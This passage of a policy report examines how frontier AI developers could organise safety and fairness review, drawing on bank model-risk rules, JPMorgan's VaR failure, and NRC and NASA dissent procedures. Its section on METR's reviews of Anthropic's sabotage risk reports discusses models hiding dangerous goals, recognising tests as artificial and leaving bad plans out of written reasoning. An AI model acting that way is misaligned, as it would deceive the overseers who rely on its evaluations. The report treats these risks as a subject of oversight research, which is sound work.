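- **Retrain the filter on more Arabic examples.** *AfriGuard* (2026) describes small filters, trained on English and African-language data, that performed competitively with much larger ones. They still did better in English, so retraining might not close the whole gap.
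- **Check blocked requests again.** A slower, more accurate model could review whatever the filter blocks, which is only about 3% of the Arabic traffic. If it released 200 of the 300 harmless questions and wrongly released 5 of the 980 harmful requests, the filter would miss 25 in 1,000 instead of 60.
- **Give vetted chemists a looser filter.** This helps people who can prove their profession, but not a student who asks an innocent question.

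Retraining can help without simply moving errors from one group to another. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), training emotion-detection software with African American English in mind narrowed gaps in false alarms about anger and disgust, without major new errors on other text. The study did not test safety filters, so it supports retraining them only by analogy.

Moving one threshold for everyone is less promising, because *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity filter flagged harmless African American English more often than standard English at every threshold.

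The second check seems the best choice for the Arabic filter because it lowers wrongful blocks to the English rate and keeps misses below the developer's limit of 30. Someone would still have to confirm both figures on new requests.

### What separate reviewers could miss

In the Arabic example, the two specialists disagree about both versions, so a manager who read both reports would notice the conflict. The greater danger is that they review different versions at different times. The safety team might approve the existing filter in March and the fairness team the looser one in April. If nobody repeated the safety tests, the developer would release a filter that misses three times as many harmful requests, even though each team had approved the version it saw.

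Averages can hide a problem from both the safety team and the fairness team. Anthropic tested harmful and harmless requests in seven languages but published one combined figure for each set. Without the website's instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful requests. If the tests were split equally among the languages and all the failures were in one language, the failure rate there would be about 37%. That is very unlikely, but the combined figure can't rule it out. The refusal rate for harmless requests is more reassuring because a combined rate of zero means the rate was zero in every language. But Anthropic ran both tests without some of the safeguards that customers encounter, so neither figure measures how evenly those safeguards work across languages.

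Separate teams could avoid these mistakes by exchanging results and repeating both sets of tests whenever a safeguard changes. This is a strong objection to merging the teams. A single team could also make these mistakes if its safety and fairness specialists didn't talk to each other.

The executive who approves the release already sees both findings, but may not realise from two short summaries that the remedy in one undoes the result in the other. A reviewer who understands both tests, who could belong to either team, needs to explain this before the executive decides.

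### The case for keeping the teams apart

Reviewing safety findings takes different skills from reviewing fairness findings. A safety reviewer looks for an approach that defeats a filter, so a single success can matter more than many failed attempts. A fairness reviewer usually compares rates across large groups and must make sure the comparison is fair.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that a model called GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. Much of the gap came from the choice of test sentences. Eight of the 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the test included such sentences for only some groups. When the researchers compared identical sentences and changed only the group, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8.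 Differences in how often models missed real hate speech mostly remained in the same comparison. A chemist hired to test weapons filters would probably not have noticed that the choice of sentences had widened the gap.

The labels in a test can be biased too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which people became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning that its author probably wrote in African American English. A reviewer who treated the original labels as correct would have marked the filter correct whenever it repeated the labellers' mistakes.

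Few people work across both fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The division may be less complete than that suggests, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, although a single keyword could be enough to qualify.

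The teams may also need different sensitive information. Fairness reviewers may need data on users' race or sex, and safety reviewers may need transcripts that contain instructions for making weapons. Keeping the teams apart means fewer people see both. The relevant law differs too. A fairness reviewer may need to know how courts judge discrimination in hiring, which is of little use for reviewing chemical weapons risks.

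Supporters of separate teams also worry that one subject will crowd out the other. Roytburg and Miller describe the "distraction argument" that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. In a joint team, a manager facing a release deadline could always judge a possible catastrophe more urgent than a gap in wrongful blocks. The reverse could also happen, because wrongful blocks produce complaints and lost sales every day, while a successful safeguard against a rare catastrophe produces no visible event.

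There is little evidence that work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on fairness inside developers. The company employee who told Reuel and colleagues that bias was something "we downplay" blamed politics, not catastrophic risk. A separate fairness team would have faced the same political pressure but might have been harder to ignore.

### How banks divide the work

Banks have divided similar work for decades. Model validators check whether a lending model predicts well, while fair-lending staff check whether it discriminates. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has sections on model development, validation, governance and vendors' products, but none devoted to fair lending.

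For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a designated fair-lending unit. Model-risk staff tend to want to lose as little accuracy as possible, while fair-lending staff will accept a small loss if it narrows the gap between groups. One engineer said the two have to "hash it out".

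Banks rarely give the two teams a rule for settling such arguments. Some build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. Many just remove one variable at a time and check how the results change. Business executives make the final decision and can reject the fair-lending team's advice if they are willing to accept the legal risk.

Many banks also keep data on race and sex from the people who build the models, because using it in a lending decision could itself be illegal discrimination. Some hide the fairness results from them too. One engineer told Black and colleagues that builders would hear only that they had to change the model, not how to change it. Several interviewees thought this arrangement worked badly for large, complex models.

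As a compromise, one bank lets its builders use an automatic tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race, and limits how often they can run it so that they can't work out the underlying data. A frontier developer could similarly give its safety team error rates by group without giving it the users' personal data.

Separate teams still need to look beyond their own subjects. *From gatekeeper to coach*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes a model risk manager whose bank had started using opaque machine learning models for credit decisions. The manager raised an awkward question about fair-lending rules, which require banks to tell applicants why they were rejected.

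The interviews suggest that separation alone won't protect a fairness team, though they don't show whether separate teams lead to fairer lending. Black and colleagues found that banks did fairness work mainly because regulators inspected it, and some interviewees said it wouldn't happen otherwise. That support is weakening, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for unintentional discrimination from its main rule on equal credit. A fairness team at an AI developer would have even less outside support if no regulator inspected its work.

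### Two teams, one register

A developer could keep its safety and fairness specialists separate but give them one register of findings, one severity scale and one decision meeting. This looks like the best arrangement for most developers, though nobody seems to have tested it in practice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a comparison of 3,555 papers, offers some support. It found that safety and ethics researchers differ in approach but share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, all of which a common register could help address.

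For each finding, the register would list the exact version of the model and safeguard, the languages and groups tested, and the rates of both kinds of error. Anyone proposing a change to a safeguard would have to record in it the expected effect on the other team's findings. The old approvals would be suspended until both teams had repeated their tests. In the March and April example, the fairness team's looser filter would automatically have gone back to the safety team.

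A common severity scale is harder to design. Anthropic already rates ways around its cyber safeguards by how far they extend an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily others could discover them. All four concern the attacker, so a wrongful block has no place on the scale. A joint scale might look like this:

| Level | Safety example | Fairness example | Response |
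|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The filter misses requests for information that is easy to find elsewhere | One group has to rephrase harmless questions more often | Fix by a fixed date |
| Medium | A known method gets limited but real help with a crime | One group often can't get ordinary medical or legal information | Fix before the next release |
| High | A repeatable method gets useful help with a weapon that could kill many people | A tool wrongly denies one group jobs or urgent medical help, and the people affected can't tell | Do not release until the decision meeting has settled it |

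The level determines how quickly the developer must respond and who has to attend the meeting. It shouldn't be used to add findings together, because there is no sensible formula for how many wrongful blocks equal one chemical attack. The scale also needs to allow high-level fairness findings and set deadlines for low-level ones. Otherwise every fairness finding would rank below every safety finding, and fairness problems would never get fixed.

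At the meeting, both teams would present results from the same version, along with the remedies they had tried. A named executive would then decide and record the reasons. Each team should keep its own budget and right to object in writing, so a manager can't settle a disagreement by moving staff from one team to the other.

For the Arabic filter, the fairness finding might be rated low and the looser filter's safety finding might be rated high. Those at the meeting would reject the looser filter, but the wrongful blocks would stay on the register with a deadline, and the fairness team could press for the second check.

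## The right to challenge a finding

The fairness team can press for a second check on the Arabic filter, but that helps only if someone at the company has to respond. US bank supervisors dealt with a similar problem when they told banks how to avoid relying on faulty statistical models for jobs such as valuing investments or predicting which borrowers will repay. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" the guiding principle for checking such models.

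### What banks mean by effective challenge

Effective challenge means critical review that can get a model changed. Under SR 11-7, it depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they work separately from the people who build the model and if their pay depends on how well they review. Competence requires technical skill and a good knowledge of the business that will use the model. Influence comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers.

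Supervisors expected validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. They also suggested judging validators' influence by whether a bank could point to cases in which it had changed a model, or the way it used one, because of a validation. An AI developer could apply the same test. If its reviewers have raised 50 objections and none has changed anything, they probably lack influence, however good their work is.

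The Federal Reserve was sceptical about relying on a model's users to challenge it, because users mostly complain about results that hurt them. A product team at an AI developer likewise has little reason to question a finding that lets it release on time.

Validation itself had three parts, and each has a rough equivalent at a frontier developer:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns whether the design and assumptions make sense. A reviewer would ask whether 300 simple requests can support a claim about determined attackers.
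- **Outcomes analysis** compares what the model predicted with what happened. If the developer expected its filter to block 1% of harmless questions, the reviewer would check the logs.
- **Ongoing monitoring** looks for changes that make the original validation out of date, such as a new tool or a new group of customers.

Outcomes analysis is the hardest to transfer. A bank that makes thousands of loans finds out how many borrowers default. A developer's reviewers can't wait for a catastrophe to test an estimate that the risk of one is "very low", so they have to rely on lesser incidents and near misses.

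Under SR 11-7, if validators found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank was also supposed to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed the deficiencies. If a model couldn't be validated before use, for example because there wasn't enough data yet, the bank had to tell the model's users and senior managers, and add other controls.

### What changed in 2026

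On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines effective challenge in much the same way, but refers to expertise, independence and organisational standing instead of competence, incentives and influence. Validation still normally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

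The new guidance, SR 26-2, gives validators less support than SR 11-7 did. The Federal Reserve states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. SR 26-2 also ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to organisational structure. This is partly a change of emphasis, because SR 11-7 already used actions and outcomes to judge independence. But SR 26-2 omits validators' explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, as well as the advice to link validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

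The third change, which matters most here, is that SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The supervisors call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) reports that the supervisors plan to ask for public comments on AI model risk separately. For now, the best-known official account of effective challenge does not apply to the models that frontier developers build, even when a bank uses them.

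Britain and Canada have kept AI within their general principles. Britain's are in SS1/23, from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, and Canada's are in Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions.

| Guidance | Who it covers | Challenge | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, 2011 to 2026) | Banks of all sizes | Validators have authority to challenge and to take findings higher | No exclusion |
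| SR 26-2 (US, from April 2026) | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Validators have the standing to get changes made, but supervisors won't enforce the guidance | Excludes generative and agentic AI |
| SS1/23 (UK, from May 2024) | Banks with approval to use their own models to calculate capital | Independent validation, with a senior manager responsible for the whole framework | No exclusion |
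| E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Independent review, in proportion to the model's risk | Explicitly includes AI and machine learning |

AI developers could copy the British approach of making a named senior manager responsible for the framework, so that a committee can't easily ignore an objection without explanation. The Central Bank of the UAE goes further by requiring that validators be able to present their views to senior managers and the board, and that internal auditors check whether banks are allowing a suitable amount of time to fix each problem.

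### The model that JPMorgan approved

None of these documents guarantees that challenge will work. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty risk model in January 2012. That year the bank's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose payouts depend on whether borrowers repay their debts.

The model estimated value at risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 20. The office was over its VaR limit when it introduced the new model, so it stood to gain from a lower estimate. As a case study on the website Forensic Legibility points out, the bank let the office propose a change to the measure used to judge its own compliance. A research team at an AI developer would be in a similar position if it could rewrite the test used to decide whether its model is too dangerous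 to release.

JPMorgan had a separate group to review models. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the bank's task force later reported that this group had found the calculations were done on spreadsheets and were "error prone". Henrico Dolfing (2024) quotes the bank's description of staff copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another.

The bank approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the calculations. The task force concluded that the reviewers had no good reason to expect the office to do this in time. The office never automated the calculations, and neither the reviewers nor the office's risk managers checked whether it had.

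Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that one of the formulas contained an error that lowered VaR. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the two calculations would be:

correct: 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%

spreadsheet: 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so every movement looked half as large as it was. In a simple model where gains and losses follow a bell curve, VaR is proportional to the size of these movements:

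VaR = 1.645 × volatility × value of the portfolio

If the volatility estimate is half what it should be, the VaR estimate is too. Losses should exceed a correct VaR estimate on 5% of days but would exceed the halved one on about 21%, or about 12 days out of 60 instead of three. The bank's real model was more complicated, but comparing its estimates with actual losses would have had a good chance of revealing an error this large. The task force found that the reviewers had asked for only limited testing of this kind.

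Other warnings failed to change the decision. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an analysis of the investigation into the trades, reports that the new model cut the calculated risk by 50% overnight. The formula may not explain the whole fall, because the new model also used a different method. Another of the bank's models indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, but a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". According to Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*, someone in another part of the bank spotted an error in the office's calculations.

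Every element of effective challenge was weak to some degree. The reviewers missed the formula error, which suggests they lacked either competence or time. Some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge it, according to the CFO. The US securities regulator, the SEC, found that a separate group that checked the value of the office's investments had been ineffective.

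The reviewers' lack of influence seems to have been the decisive failure, though. They correctly saw that the spreadsheets were dangerous, then accepted a promise to replace them. If their approval had expired when the office missed its deadline, the bank would have had to fix the spreadsheets or return to the old model. The bank returned to the old model in May, but by then the traders had built up the portfolio, and its losses kept growing for months.

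The case also makes SR 26-2's treatment of spreadsheets look unwise. SR 11-7 warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to errors, but SR 26-2 mentions them only to exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. JPMorgan's VaR model would still qualify because it was statistical, but a reviewer might well check only the statistics and assume that checking the division was someone else's job.

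### From objection to retest

A frontier developer could turn effective challenge into a procedure with eight parts:

1. **Objection.** The reviewer quotes the claim they dispute and names the version of the model or safeguard it concerns.
2. **Evidence.** They attach test results or an argument, and state what would change their mind.
3. **Severity.** They rate how much harm could follow and how much of the finding depends on the disputed point.
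4. **Deadline.** The developer has a fixed time to answer and, if necessary, to fix the problem.
5. **Written answer.** The team behind the finding accepts or rejects each point and gives its reasons.
6. **Decision.** The company withdraws the finding, keeps it, or keeps it on conditions. Each condition has a date and a consequence for missing it.
7. **Named decision-maker.** One person takes the decision. They must not have produced the finding, and the reviewer must be able to appeal to someone above them.
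8. **Retest.** The reviewer checks the remedy on new data before anyone closes the objection.

The two severity ratings measure how much harm is at stake and how wrong the finding is. They need not match, because a finding may be completely wrong about something that does little harm, or mostly right about something that could kill many people. The harm rating should determine whether the developer needs a hold, which blocks a release until someone has settled the objection, and the error rating should determine whether the finding can stand.

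Banks already keep records of this kind. The Federal Reserve mentions tracking "recommendations, responses, and exceptions" as one use of good documentation. The table shows what a complete challenge record might look like for the Arabic filter.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | "Chemistry filter version 12 works equally well in every supported language." (Safeguards team, 20 January) |
| Objection | The filter wrongly blocks harmless questions three times as often in Arabic as in English. (Fairness team, 2 March) |
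| Evidence | It blocked 300 of 10,000 harmless questions in Arabic and 100 of 10,000 in English. Transcripts attached. |
| Severity | Harm: low, because most users can rephrase. Effect on the finding: critical, because "equally well" is false. |
| Deadline | Answer by 9 March, remedy by 30 April. |
| Written answer | We accept the figures. We won't loosen the filter, because it would then miss 6% of harmful Arabic requests instead of 2%. We propose a second model to recheck blocked questions. (Safeguards team, 8 March) |
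| Decision | Withdraw the finding. Keep the filter running and add the second check. If it isn't working by 30 April, we will not release another model with this filter. |
| Decision-maker | R. Keller, chief risk officer, 11 March |
| Retest | On new requests, the filter and second check blocked 108 of 10,000 harmless Arabic questions and missed 100 of 4,000 harmful ones, or 2.5%. The limit is 3%. (Both teams, 24 April) |
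| Closed | By the fairness team, 27 April. Reopen if either model changes. |

If the deadline is missed, the record blocks the next release but leaves an existing filter running. A developer can keep using its old model if the approval of a new one lapses, but switching off a chemical weapons filter because its approval lapsed would be far more dangerous than leaving it on.

The retest also has to be large enough. If the teams had tried only 1,000 harmful requests and the filter had missed 25, the measured miss rate would still have been 2.5%, but the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 3.5%, above the developer's limit. With 4,000 requests, the upper bound is about 2.98%, just under the limit.

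The chief risk officer could have rejected the objection. The fairness team could not then have closed it as resolved, and anyone reading the record later would have seen that the team still disagreed.

### What Anthropic changed after METR's reviews

The most detailed public example of challenge at a frontier developer concerns Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its own models. METR and an internal Anthropic team that tests the company's arguments about model safety reviewed the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic published both reviews and named the report's authors and internal reviewers. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the report a big deal as a precedent, though the post's author was not surprised that Anthropic rated the risk as very low.

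An exchange between METR and Anthropic shows why reviewers should be able to ask follow-up questions. METR asked whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on its models' written reasoning, which could teach the models to leave bad plans out of it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

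METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

In the second exchange, about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about its draft of 11 February 2026. METR returned its review on 25 February, and the revised report followed on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates each objection as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, and a critical one would probably change the report's main conclusion. METR found no critical issues.

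| Issues raised by METR | Pilot report, 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, before revision | 6 | 8 |
| Significant, after revision | 3 | 6 |
| Minor, before revision | 17 | 15 |
| Minor, after revision | 9 | 9 |

The counts understate how much Anthropic addressed in the pilot, because some of the issues in METR's final review were new. They also don't measure how important each change was.

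Some of the changes were substantial. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals, mainly because of how the company used reinforcement learning. METR objected that such goals could also come from earlier stages of training, but dropped the objection after the revision. The second edition of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates the reasoning behind Anthropic's claim as sufficient.

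In another case, Anthropic used private evidence to persuade METR to downgrade an issue from significant to minor. METR had doubted a scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic explained how it had checked the results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Its staff had looked at those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest.

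Anthropic and METR still disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic claimed this was very unlikely. METR was uncertain, because the model might recognise the tests as artificial, and because people had found it misbehaving in minor ways that Anthropic's assessment had missed. But METR agreed that the overall risk was very low.

METR also objected to how Anthropic reported a survey of its staff. According to Anthropic, none of the 16 participants believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

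The five people who changed their answers after the follow-up may have misunderstood the original question. But METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and could not tell how much without a fuller account of it. Anthropic had published the original answers in another document, so it had not hidden them. A proper challenge record would also have shown who contacted the five, what they were asked and why each person changed their mind.

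METR later raised a similar concern about Anthropic's report on automated research. METR argued that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and that Anthropic had not considered the danger this might pose.

These exchanges contain about half of the eight-part procedure. METR made specific objections, gave evidence for them and rated their severity. Anthropic answered, although many of its answers are private. The reviews set no deadline for acting on METR's recommendations, such as expanding monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. They also do not name anyone at Anthropic who decided which objections to accept.

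It is also sometimes unclear why an objection was closed. In its updated review, METR removed a significant issue about the lack of testable claims on the capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage, but in the summary it still complained of "a relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about the tasks Opus 4.6 could perform. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic fixed one part of the problem and not the other.

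Timing was a bigger limitation because Opus 4.6 was already public, so METR's review could improve the report but not delay the release. As with the report on automated research, METR drew some of its confidence from the model's record since release. Bank supervisors allow validation after first use, but they treat it as an exception that calls for extra controls.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the publication of METR's review, but did not. The only change it obtained was a rewording of one minor issue, because the original wording would have revealed confidential information about training. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove sensitive information but not block a whole review. That seems a reasonable minimum, since a developer that can suppress criticism can make it appear that even a rigorous reviewer found no problems.

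### Could the records do more harm than good?

Challenge records could turn into box-ticking. Reviewers could raise easy objections to look busy, and developers could fix those while ignoring the hard ones. Banking gives some support to this worry. In a survey of model validation by GARP, an association of risk professionals, every respondent said validation added value, but the most common reason they gave for having a validation function was that regulators required it.

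JPMorgan's reviewers also recorded the problem with the spreadsheets and included a remedy in the approval. This did not help because nobody had to look at the record again. A retest and an automatic consequence for missing a deadline are therefore more useful than extra fields on the form.

A developer should also make routine objections quick to file. A reviewer who needs two hours to report a mislabelled chart will stop reporting such errors. The full procedure makes sense for objections that could change a finding or a release, while a shared list is enough for the rest. Once a year, internal auditors could sample closed objections and check whether the promised changes were made. The sample should include some objections that reviewers rated as minor, in case anyone has been lowering ratings to avoid a hold.

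The number of objections is a poor measure of success. A company could receive few objections because its findings are good or because its reviewers are afraid. A better measure is how often an objection changed something the developer would rather have left alone, as when Anthropic had to correct its answer about training pressure.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. In a US lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents. Suppose someone sues over an attack that a filter should have prevented, and a reviewer had warned about the same weakness in writing six months earlier. That warning would hurt the company in court, so its lawyers might advise reviewers to raise such concerns only in conversation, or ask to supervise the reviews themselves so that the company can try to keep them confidential.

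But avoiding records doesn't remove the liability. JPMorgan paid $1.02 billion in penalties over its losses, according to Henrico Dolfing, and regulators objected to its weak controls as well as the losses. The SEC noted that the bank had told investors its disclosure controls were effective, when an ineffective control group had helped keep it from detecting the full losses. A developer that tells the public it reviews its models independently might face a similar problem if it couldn't produce evidence of the reviews.

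A good record can also help a company defend itself. The entry for the Arabic filter shows that the developer took the complaint seriously, had a safety reason for refusing the simplest remedy and fixed the problem within two months. The dangerous records are those that show a clear warning from a reviewer and no reply, and a company can avoid most of them by replying.

The developer can't avoid all legal risk from objections, because the decision-maker will sometimes reject one that turns out to be right. Reviewers can limit the risk by describing evidence and leaving legal conclusions to lawyers. "The filter blocked 300 of 10,000 questions" is more useful to an engineer than "the filter is discriminatory", and less useful to someone suing the company. The developer has to accept the remaining risk. If it lets lawyers soften objections before the decision-maker reads them, it may protect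 itself in court but release a model it would otherwise have held back.

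## The right to escalate

If the chief risk officer had rejected the fairness team's objection to the Arabic filter, the team could have used an escalation right to take the objection to someone more senior. How much that helps depends on what that person is required to do in response.

### Four separate powers

A right to escalate can include four different powers: to get a hearing from a higher authority, to force a written decision, to impose a hold, and to tell outsiders. Suppose a product manager decides, over the safety reviewer's objection, to release the looser version of the Arabic filter, which misses 6% of harmful requests although the developer's limit is 3%.

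| Power | What the reviewer gains | What management can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing | Someone above the manager learns of the objection | Listen politely and release the filter |
| A written decision | A named person must accept or reject the objection and give reasons | Reject it for poor reasons and release the filter |
| A hold | The release stops until someone settles the objection | Overrule the reviewer and lift the hold |
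| Telling outsiders | Customers, officials or the public can respond | Release the filter anyway, and perhaps punish the reviewer |

Under a hold, delay works against the manager, who then has every reason to get the board committee to decide quickly. Without a hold, a committee that puts the matter off until next month has in effect sided with the manager.

Telling outsiders is less predictable, because nobody inside the company controls what happens next. It may also achieve little. Upstart's monitor could publish its disagreement with the lender but could not make the lender adopt a fairer model.

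### Where an objection can go

Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements for handling the serious findings of an embedded evaluator.

| Route | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No formal route | Developers can accept it easily and use their existing procedures | Senior people may never learn of the finding, and the evaluator has no recourse |
| A named senior safety officer | One person has clear responsibility for the response | The officer may play down bad news or lack the authority to act on it |
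| The board or another oversight body | Provides a second check if management fails to act | Works only if the body is independent and can compel action |
| A government body | Officials may be able to investigate and require changes | Adds legal and reputational risk, which may deter developers from inviting evaluators |

METR seems to have had no formal route for escalating its findings during its three-week test at Anthropic. Anthropic still acted quickly. It fixed one bug, which had left some AI agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of METR finding it. A formal route would have mattered if Anthropic had refused to act.

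Charnock and colleagues recommend escalating findings in three steps. A senior safety officer would receive every finding and be accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. A government body would become involved only if these internal routes failed. They expect this last step to be hard to arrange while evaluations remain voluntary.

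They also want the developer to publish its reasons for declining any recommendation, which would give evaluators something close to a forced written decision.

The order is sensible, but the choice of officer matters. Charnock and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as an example. That officer also approves releases, so an objection to a release could go to the person who approved it.

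Charnock and colleagues do not specify what should trigger escalation. Without a clear trigger, the reviewer and the developer can spend weeks arguing about whether an objection is serious enough to escalate. The challenge record could supply one. Any objection with a high harm rating would go to the board committee if it was still unsettled at its deadline. The deadline should still apply after an outside evaluator leaves. Otherwise, the evaluator may not learn until the next review that the developer did nothing.

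### What the oversight bodies can decide

When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee in September 2024, it said the committee could, together with the full board, delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The committee kept the power to stop a release when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) suggests that the committee's chair may have one of the most important jobs in the technology industry.

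The committee's power is separate from a reviewer's right to bring objections to the committee. Even if the committee could stop any release, it would be of little use to a reviewer whose objection never got past the head of research.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, they would eventually elect a majority. This gives them influence over who governs the company, but no direct power to block a model. If a reviewer brought them an urgent objection, they might be sympathetic and could press the directors to act. But replacing directors would take too long to stop a release planned for the following week.

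An internal escalation route also has to survive reorganisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the preparedness team as the third safety structure OpenAI has taken apart, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. A reviewer who could escalate only through the head of such a team would have lost that route. Writing the route into the board committee's charter would make it harder to remove by accident.

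### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a formal procedure for staff who think the agency has taken the wrong position. An employee normally starts by discussing the problem with a supervisor. If that fails, the employee can file a *differing professional opinion*. A three-person panel, including one member chosen by the employee, examines it and reports to the head of the office concerned. The employee can appeal the office head's decision to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official.

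A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, covers documents still in draft. The employee's objection and a written response go with the draft to the manager who signs it. This is the better model for a release decision because the manager sees the objection before signing.

An employee who files a differing professional opinion gets a hearing and a written decision, but filing does not pause the activity in dispute. Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. In July 2013 he filed an opinion arguing that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that, given new information about nearby faults, the plant met the earthquake requirements in its licence. The NRC rejected his view and then, in September 2014, his appeal. The plant remained in service during those 14 months.

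Peck may have been wrong about the risk, but an employee who was right could have waited just as long. The NRC sets target times for the stages, and managers can extend them. A frontier developer might release several models in 14 months, so it would need time limits measured in days.

The office head who makes the first decision in this procedure may be defending that office's own position. Some NRC employees have also said that raising a differing view led to reprisals, which the agency forbids.

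### Dissent at NASA

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The board that investigated the accident recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme, with no responsibility for its schedule or cost.

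NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Their funding does not come from the projects they check. They work alongside a procedure called *formal dissent*, which anyone on a team can use:

1. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions, and their reasons.
2. They take this joint document to the next level of management.
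3. The manager there makes a decision and records it.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal, level by level, to the NASA Administrator.

NASA expects managers to resolve a dissent quickly but sets no standard deadline. In urgent cases, the two sides can make their arguments orally and finish the paperwork later.

The joint document is worth copying. METR and Anthropic still disagreed after their exchange about Opus 4.6, and a page listing the facts they agreed on would have helped a board member see exactly where they differed.

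The technical authorities must also agree that a safety risk is acceptable before a project manager formally accepts it. This comes close to a hold, but someone higher up can override it. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely the next month.

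The safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a launch with a 1-in-50 chance of disaster would succeed 98% of the time. But the procedure made clear who had taken the risk and against whose advice. Its main weaknesses are that it depends on people being willing to dissent, and that the person who makes the final decision is also responsible for NASA's schedule and budget.

### Publication and the dispute over editorial control

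A reviewer who has lost every internal appeal may still be able to publish the objection. That possibility alone can make managers take an objection more seriously, provided they can't decide what the report says.

In September 2026, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said the companies feared for their trade secrets and still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

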